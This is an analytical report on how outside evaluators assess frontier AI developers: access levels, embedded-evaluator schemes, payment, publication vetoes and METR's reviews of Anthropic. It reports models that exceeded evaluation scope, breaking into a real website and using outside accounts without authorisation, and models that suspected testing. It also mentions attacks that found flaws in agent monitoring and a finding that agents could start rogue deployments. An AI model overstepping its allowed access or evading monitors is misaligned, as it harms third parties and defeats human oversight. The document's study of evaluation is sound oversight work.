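In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. METR examined that part of the document using a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.)

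The two parts of METR's finding are compatible because the risk depends on what current models could do and what would stop them, while the threshold concerns the pace of development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs. A company could meet both conditions while its present models remained fairly safe, and the warning would still be useful because later models would arrive sooner.

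This would be a blind spot in judgement, because no single test measures whether the threshold has been crossed. Someone has to choose a measure of capability, decide which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained one, and estimate how much of the change is due to AI. Suppose a capability index is rising by 22 points a year. Progress has more than doubled if the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year, but not if it was 12. Two careful people with the same data could therefore reach different answers by choosing different earlier periods.

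Anthropic had also updated its policy's threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, according to the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026). Staff applying a new threshold have few earlier decisions to compare theirs with, and an outsider may well interpret the same wording differently.

METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. "Plausible" could describe a probability well below one half, so Anthropic might accept METR's estimate and still believe that it had not crossed. Whether the company should act then depends on how likely a crossing must be to justify precautions. Let *p* be the probability that the threshold has been crossed, *C* the loss from taking precautions too early, and *L* the loss from taking them too late. Acting early has the lower expected loss when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than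 *C*/(*C* + *L*). If being late is four times as bad as being early, the company should act once the probability exceeds 20%. 80,000 Hours reports that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Wrongly concluding that it has not yet crossed could therefore delay these protections.

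METR published its review in November, along with a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered progress up to October. Anthropic's staff wrote in August, before those data existed. METR's finding concerns the models as they stood in July, but a few more months of fast progress make it easier to recognise that an acceleration had begun.

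It is also unclear how much Anthropic had missed. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions about acceleration matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the company had started the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR published. Anthropic was evidently watching the trend, but it may have been wrong to decide that the trend had not yet reached the threshold.

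In the same week as METR's review, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That is closer to METR's view than the August statement was, but it still puts the crossing in the future. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this METR caused, because Anthropic was tracking the same acceleration in its own data.

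### How strong the evidence is

The table sets out who vouches for each part of the test.

| Case | Developer had looked, or should have | Developer had missed it | Outsider found it | Something changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments | Yes: OpenAI and METR | Probably: OpenAI admits gaps, but in a draft | Yes: OpenAI and METR | Yes: OpenAI and METR |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Yes: OpenAI | Probably: inferred from the fixes | Yes: OpenAI | Yes: OpenAI |
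| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other | Yes: both companies | No for sycophancy, unclear for misuse | Yes: the company that ran the test | Unclear: OpenAI points to GPT-5 |
| DeepMind's safety case | Yes: the published argument | Probably: the reviewers, from the published argument | Yes: the reviewers, and readers can check | No known change |
| Anthropic's threshold | Yes: Anthropic and METR | Unclear: Anthropic says it shares many of METR's views | Possibly: METR calls a crossing plausible | Partly: Anthropic has promised an analysis and new measures |

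The two cases that come closest to passing the whole test both involve OpenAI, and in both the evidence is weakest on what the company knew beforehand. A developer could easily settle that question by giving the evaluator a dated list of known problems before the work starts. If it wants the evaluator to search without hints, it could seal the list until the work ends.

These five cases are evidence that outside evaluators can find problems developers missed, but they cannot show how often that happens. Developers and evaluators have more reason to publish a review that led to improvements than one that found nothing, and a developer with the right to block publication can suppress an embarrassing result.

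Two further exercises suggest that these findings were not flukes. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents found several novel vulnerabilities. So did a three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR published those results in October 2026. "Novel" is METR's own judgement, but both companies have large safety teams, and one or two outsiders still found weaknesses at each in three weeks.

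METR has also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. A series of reviews is more informative than a single success because readers can see whether the evaluator ever disagrees. In November, METR agreed that the risk was low, which told Anthropic nothing new on that point. But six months earlier, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found the company's February argument inadequate. That objection makes METR's later agreement more useful as confirmation than approval from a reviewer that had never objected.

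## The access an outside evaluator needs

An outside evaluator's findings depend heavily on what the developer lets it see and use. METR could dispute Anthropic's judgement about its early-warning threshold because Anthropic had shown METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of unpublished data. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from the published text. It found a weak premise, but it could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory.

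Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that more access reduces both false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and false positives, where it overstates one. More access also requires the developer to give something up, mostly secrecy and staff time. More of one part usually can't make up for too little of another. An evaluator who has read the whole training dataset may still fail to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) without access to the model's internals.

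### Access to the model

An evaluator without access before release has to test the public product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Anything dangerous the evaluator finds is already available to the public.

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. This access can include much more than an ordinary account offers. Under black-box access, Charnock and colleagues include checkpoints from different stages of training, the chain of thought, and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator may also be able to switch off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs.

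Testing the helpful-only version shows how much capability the released model's refusals conceal. Suppose a released model answers 10% of a set of dangerous biology questions and its helpful-only version answers 80%. The safeguards withhold the 70-point difference only until someone gets around them. Sharing the helpful-only version is risky for the developer, because a dishonest evaluator could use it for the kind of attack the safeguards exist to prevent.

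Reading the chain of thought can expose a different blind spot. For example, Apollo Research learned from GPT-5.5's reasoning that the model often suspected it was being tested. The chain of thought can also help an evaluator tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it.

Even with this access, evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the results depend on which ones they think of. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

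Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to change it. The evaluator may fine-tune the model, or train it further, on data the evaluator chooses. This can draw out abilities that prompting misses, which is why METR wanted OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material closer to the test. The evaluator may also see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If a model gives a certain one-token answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only collect answers needs thousands of them to estimate that rate. An evaluator with log-probabilities can get the rate from a single query. Log-probabilities help less with long tasks, which a model can fail in many ways.

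This level of access is riskier for the developer. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. The evaluator's fine-tuning data or notes on weak classifiers would help attackers if leaked.

White-box access, the deepest kind, lets an evaluator read and alter activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt. The evaluator can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and fine-tune the model towards any goal that can be defined mathematically. With these tools, evaluators can search for internal signs of dishonesty or bring out behaviour that no prompt has produced. They might also catch a model that is sandbagging without mentioning it in its reasoning. But the evidence for this comes from models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public.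 In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

White-box access could also let an evaluator reconstruct some of the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the evaluator work through a controlled interface, or by having the evaluator come to its offices.

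### Information about the model

An evaluator can run a test well and still misread the result without background information. Charnock and colleagues list four useful kinds: the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own evaluations, and the safeguards. Disclosure of each can range from minimal to comprehensive.

Training data gives clues to what a model may have learned. If the developer says it excluded certain virology papers, the evaluator can check whether the model can answer questions about their contents anyway. A detailed account of the data would help more, but it would show competitors how the developer selects and filters its material. Deployment information includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. An evaluator who can read it may discover that the model failed to answer a question because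 it was instructed not to.

A developer may share as little about its own tests as a yes-or-no assurance. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An honest assurance rules out a known disagreement, but it can't reveal a mistake that both parties made. With full reports and transcripts, the evaluator can find such mistakes by seeing where a task lacked a necessary file or a model cheated. The transcripts may also contain details about pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards, so a leak could do harm.

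Blind spots in a developer's reasoning are hard to find without internal documents and people to question. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. The documents included an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. An internal critique is especially useful because it shows which weaknesses the company's staff had already noticed.

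For its study of AI progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR had internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR estimated 1.9 on Anthropic's index. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR explained the difference by its inclusion of data from models not yet released. The extra data made a modest difference, since METR's 95% confidence interval (1.5 to 2.8) included the published figure.

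Some inside information is poor evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave the polls very little weight because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because one person's speedup differs from the whole company's. An evaluator with less expertise could easily have presented the 12-fold estimate as a major finding.

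Information about safeguards helps an evaluator find weaknesses in them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and US CAISI details of how their safeguards work, along with known vulnerabilities, content policies and classifier scores. But this information also makes a successful attack harder to interpret, because a criminal without it might never have found the same attack.

### What limited time costs

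Evaluators who get one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, according to Charnock and colleagues. They have to rely on existing tests and simple prompting, with little time to build a suitable harness or repeat a test that went wrong. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is at most about a quarter of that period.

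Simple probability shows why time matters for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

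*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance that 300 trials produce no failures is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-1,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 97% |
| 300 | about 1% | 74% |
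| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 5% |

At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a model that carries out 100,000 such tasks a day would fail about 100 times.

Computers can run many trials at once, so the scarce resource is often the people who read the results. Imagine a reviewer who can check 60 runs a day. In five working days the reviewer gets through 300, and in 20 days 1,200, which would cut the chance of missing the one-in-1,000 behaviour from 74% to 30%. A second reviewer would help as much as a second week. (For simplicity, Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of staff stays the same, so that more time means more hours of expert work.)

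The 3/*n* rule is optimistic in practice. Three hundred slight variations on ten prompts carry much less information than 300 unrelated prompts. The evaluator also has to recognise failures, and the model has to behave in the test as it would in use, which it may not do if it can tell it is being tested.

Long studies also give evaluators time to change their minds. Infobae reports that METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months changed several times during its eleven-week study, and that METR still lacked confidence in its conclusion at the end. If the study had lasted one week, METR could have reported only its view at that point.

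A longer evaluation ties up the developer's staff and may delay a release. The model may also change during those 20 days, and then the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public receives. If evaluators keep their access after release, they can repeat their tests on the final version, and others can check the results.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. AL1 means black-box access with minimal information, AL2 means grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 means white-box access with comprehensive information. Each level includes everything in the one below.

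| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards custom goals, and full access to classifiers |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, and detailed test methods | Adds contents of datasets, harness design, full test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
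| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
| Proposed match in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

Developers that sign the Code are expected to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define this in practical terms. It names the three standards in the last row, and Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to these partly by inference. The Code requires developers to give outsiders who monitor a model after release access to its least protected version and its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the risks and costs are similar. They acknowledge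 that others may read the Code differently and that their picture of current practice comes only from public information. A regulator could reasonably set the boundaries between levels elsewhere.

A single level can also hide uneven access. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time with the model to meet AL1, whatever they could do with it. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to offer a different level for each part of access, so an evaluator's report is more informative if it states the level for each part. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today.

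### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced its own scheme. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), sufficient access includes the models, how the company trained them and how its safeguards work.

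Unlike AL1 to AL3, Anthropic's three tiers, described in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, also set publication rights. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

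Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. The third tier has similar publication rights and also gives evaluators close to the access an employee has. METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they also have company laptops. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

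METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The last exclusion may be narrower, since another Reuters item, carried by CNA, refers only to "certain model architecture details". METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

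The third tier only partly matches AL3. An evaluator who can read all of a model's activations will normally learn something about its architecture, so the exclusion could hinder white-box testing. In other respects METR's access goes further than AL3, which is about testing a model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside a company can watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. Anthropic expects this to help them "identify blind spots", but notes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

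METR published its findings on AI progress at Anthropic three weeks after the announcement, but they did not come from the third tier. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the embedded scheme.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and test results, particularly if they also have to design their own evaluations, so some things will go unreviewed. He would judge the scheme by whether Anthropic adds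 embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

METR's study of AI progress took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a team of six could work on only two questions of similar size at once, and Anthropic's risks cover far more than two.

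Krell would still rather have the access than not. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, quoted in the same article, compared it to seeing how someone arrived at their answers after previously only being able to mark the homework. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring is evidence that small teams can be useful. One person can find a serious flaw, but it takes many more to show that a company has none. Findings from the six therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but the absence of a finding on a subject means little unless they say they examined it. METR has promised to describe openly the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

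Larger teams would not solve every problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is hard to repeat because much of it consists of conversations and documents that other teams may never have access to.

### The security cost

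Each outsider with access is another person who could leak a secret or lose a password. An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement covers only a group of six at METR. The rest of METR's staff cannot see the group's work for Anthropic, including researchers who collaborate with the group on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the six to ask colleagues for help.

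METR had strict security rules before this. In February 2026, it wrote that only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs, and that they refer to the model by an animal codename. Staff can reach most services only from approved devices. METR also warns them against confirming that it does not have access to something, because a listener could then work out by elimination what it does have access to. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

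A failure in the test environment can harm people uninvolved in the evaluation. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident in a hacking exercise run by the security company Irregular, which told OpenAI about it on 29 July 2026. Irregular had meant to keep the exercise offline and had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data when OpenAI published, but its audit was unfinished.

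Britain's AI Security Institute had an incident in the same week, with a different cause. It had deliberately connected its cyber ranges to the internet so that agents could find their own tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the models' cyber classifiers. It told the agents which systems were out of bounds but gave them no explicit rules for using the open internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without authorisation, and the rest involved another developer's models. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

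On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in an evaluation environment run by a third party. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic blamed itself for relying too heavily on that environment as a single layer of containment. If an evaluator removes a model's safeguards and the environment is the only barrier between the model and the internet, one wrong setting can put real systems at risk.

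Irregular quickly paused its evaluations and added protections to the environment. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and its rules on isolation, passwords, monitoring, when to stop a test and how soon to report an incident. Anthropic later resumed outside cyber-security testing with new controls.

Better monitoring and a second barrier around the test would limit an evaluator very little, because they leave the model's task unchanged. A clear rule about the internet would probably have helped the institute too. Cutting off the internet altogether, or keeping the safeguards on, can make a model look less capable than it is. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer for work on confidential material, may eventually let evaluators study a model more deeply with less risk to the developer's secrets, but evaluators could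 not use them to learn how a model behaves on the open internet.

The incidents are a weak argument for leaving the tests to developers, because a developer's own test environment can fail in the same way. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in an exercise that OpenAI was running.

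## Independence: selection, money and the right to publish

An evaluator with good access to a model can still depend on the developer in other ways. The developer may choose who does the evaluation, set its scope, pay for it, and decide what the evaluator can publish. Each of these controls can keep a blind spot hidden even if the evaluator is honest. A developer can also give up one and keep the others, as when an evaluator refuses the developer's money but still needs its permission to publish. The word "independent" therefore means little until readers know which controls the developer has kept.

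### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own outside evaluators. A company could pick one that it expects to be lenient. It could also unintentionally lose much of the benefit of a second tester by choosing evaluators whose methods its staff already know. Staff tend to trust such evaluators, who are more likely to overlook the same things the staff do.

Developers can also have a say in which individuals do the evaluating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds when the staff will see trade secrets. But many people with the right expertise have worked for a rival or publicly criticised the industry, so a loose reading of "conflict of interest" could exclude some of the best-informed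 candidates.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would make it harder for secrets to reach competitors, but experienced evaluators are scarce, and someone who had just found a problem at one company could not check for the same problem at another.

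### Setting the scope

Even an excellent evaluation can miss problems outside its scope. METR's first assessment inside OpenAI covers only the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and, as Mowshowitz notes, had also asked to analyse internal incidents. If a smaller training run had taught a model to deceive its supervisors, METR could study the largest run thoroughly and never find out.

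OpenAI's September plans for outside assessment were broader than the agreements it signed in November. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document listing the areas OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine, including whether its teams had followed the conditions in their own safety cases. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four November agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps to its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it may add this later.

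The scope of an evaluation also includes which people the evaluator can question. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this restriction because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where assessors could see what staff tell each other. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

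Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. There is a case for this rule, because one person's remark may be mistaken or out of date. But an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to raise it through a channel those managers control.

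Incomplete records can mislead an evaluator too. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Reuters, they ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written an honest report based on incomplete evidence.

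### Paying for the work

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still hope for more work. Suppose a firm has an 80% chance of winning a further $3 million contract if its report is mild and a 40% chance if it is harsh. A harsh report would then cost the firm $1.2 million in expected revenue.

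Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report (CNBC, 2026). Even an honest evaluator with this worry might choose a milder word or decide that an odd result needed no further tests, believing each time that it was making an ordinary professional judgement.

METR avoids this problem by working unpaid. It took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR can afford to refuse payment, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But METR's report on Opus 5.5 was still not fully independent, because Anthropic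 could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI either, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Free computing gives an evaluator less reason to please the company than a fee would, since the evaluator can't spend it on anything else. But whoever pays for the computing can limit how many tests the evaluator runs, and too small a budget can make a model look less capable than it is.

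Anthropic is paying Faculty directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic said in its announcement that the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's owner, Accenture, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore cost Accenture far more than the fee.

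Evaluators objected to ties of this kind in an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that organisations working inside frontier developers should not be owned or governed by those companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any reward that depends on the findings. They also asked developers to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. More than 200 researchers had signed by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

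Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the letter's rule on other commercial business. Some of the evaluators behind the letter may compete with Accenture for this work, which would give them an interest in the rule. The rule would also exclude large firms that could supply staff quickly, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. It still makes sense for work that relies on private judgement, because no outsider could tell whether Faculty had softened a conclusion. This commercial tie would matter less if Faculty published tests that others could repeat.

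Goodfire, which will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, is hard to place in this scheme. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well find problems that OpenAI had missed, but it is unlikely to report on OpenAI as an auditor would.

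### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It described them as illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

One clause lets an evaluator use its work for research, teaching and academic publication, subject to three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, and it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. The evaluator must also submit anything it wants to publish or disclose for OpenAI's prior written approval. This last requirement is a publication veto, a developer's contractual right to stop an evaluator from publishing. It covers the whole text, so an evaluator needs approval even after removing all confidential information. The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't limit its grounds for refusing.

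The contract also treats OpenAI's unreleased models as confidential, along with their outputs and anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it hasn't been released by the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so a result can lose this particular protection once the model comes out. But the definition applies to each version and snapshot separately, and evaluators often test early checkpoints or a helpful-only version that will never be released. Read literally, the contract keeps those results confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished model. An evaluator who found a dangerous capability in the helpful-only version might need permission to report it, even if the public model had the same capability behind its refusals.

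Another clause makes the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator could not tell readers that it had needed approval to publish. Someone who saw only a favourable report might assume that the evaluator would have been free to publish an unfavourable one. OpenAI reduced this problem by releasing the excerpts, but it did not say which evaluators had signed which terms.

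One excerpt is more permissive and appears to come from another agreement, since it uses different names for the parties. Its confidentiality obligations end after two years, except for trade secrets. Researchers can publish non-commercial work on generally available versions of OpenAI's technology without treating the results as confidential. They need written approval to publish results from other versions until the two years end. By then, a newer model will probably have replaced the one they tested.

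OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check their factual accuracy. It also argues that non-disclosure agreements let it share material that evaluators would not otherwise see. Some evaluators have published detailed work after such a review, including METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on o1, an earlier OpenAI model. The cuts to METR's work seem to have been modest. Lucas Sato of METR listed them as details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and said they did not affect METR's conclusions.

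OpenAI could achieve both of its aims without a veto, by pointing out errors for the evaluator to correct and asking for particular secrets to be removed. A veto also lets it block accurate findings that reveal nothing sensitive. OpenAI may never have blocked such a finding, but if it had, the contract would have made it difficult for an evaluator to say so.

OpenAI had relaxed some of these terms by late 2026, but unevenly. When METR and Redwood Research attacked its monitoring system in July and August, they gave the company a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Transluce has better terms for its pilot. It has editorial control over its report and can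 say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so part of the 2025 restriction remains. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees the company's safety work.

### Influence without a veto

A developer can influence a report that it has no right to approve. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is a useful example because METR described the pressures on its own work. The four participating developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report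 without needing their approval.

A company could silently leave the project for any reason until it had approved some of its information for publication. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after an embarrassing finding, readers would not have known. METR offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers. The pilot had no established template, and the companies might have refused to take part without it.

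Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it had a relatively high bar for objecting to one. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

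Any careful author drops claims that are both weak and marginal, but METR might have worked harder to confirm an unflattering claim if it had not needed the company's goodwill. A claim that looks weak after a day's work may look solid after a week. Avoiding comparisons can also hide a blind spot. If three companies monitored a particular kind of agent and the fourth did not, comparing them would be the easiest way to reveal the gap.

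METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It says the companies had no power to approve the report and, apart from the cases it noted, redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor changes, to correct details or add information. Its main finding, that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, also counts in its favour because a company would be unlikely to welcome it. METR still thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what developers disclose to the assessor and the public.

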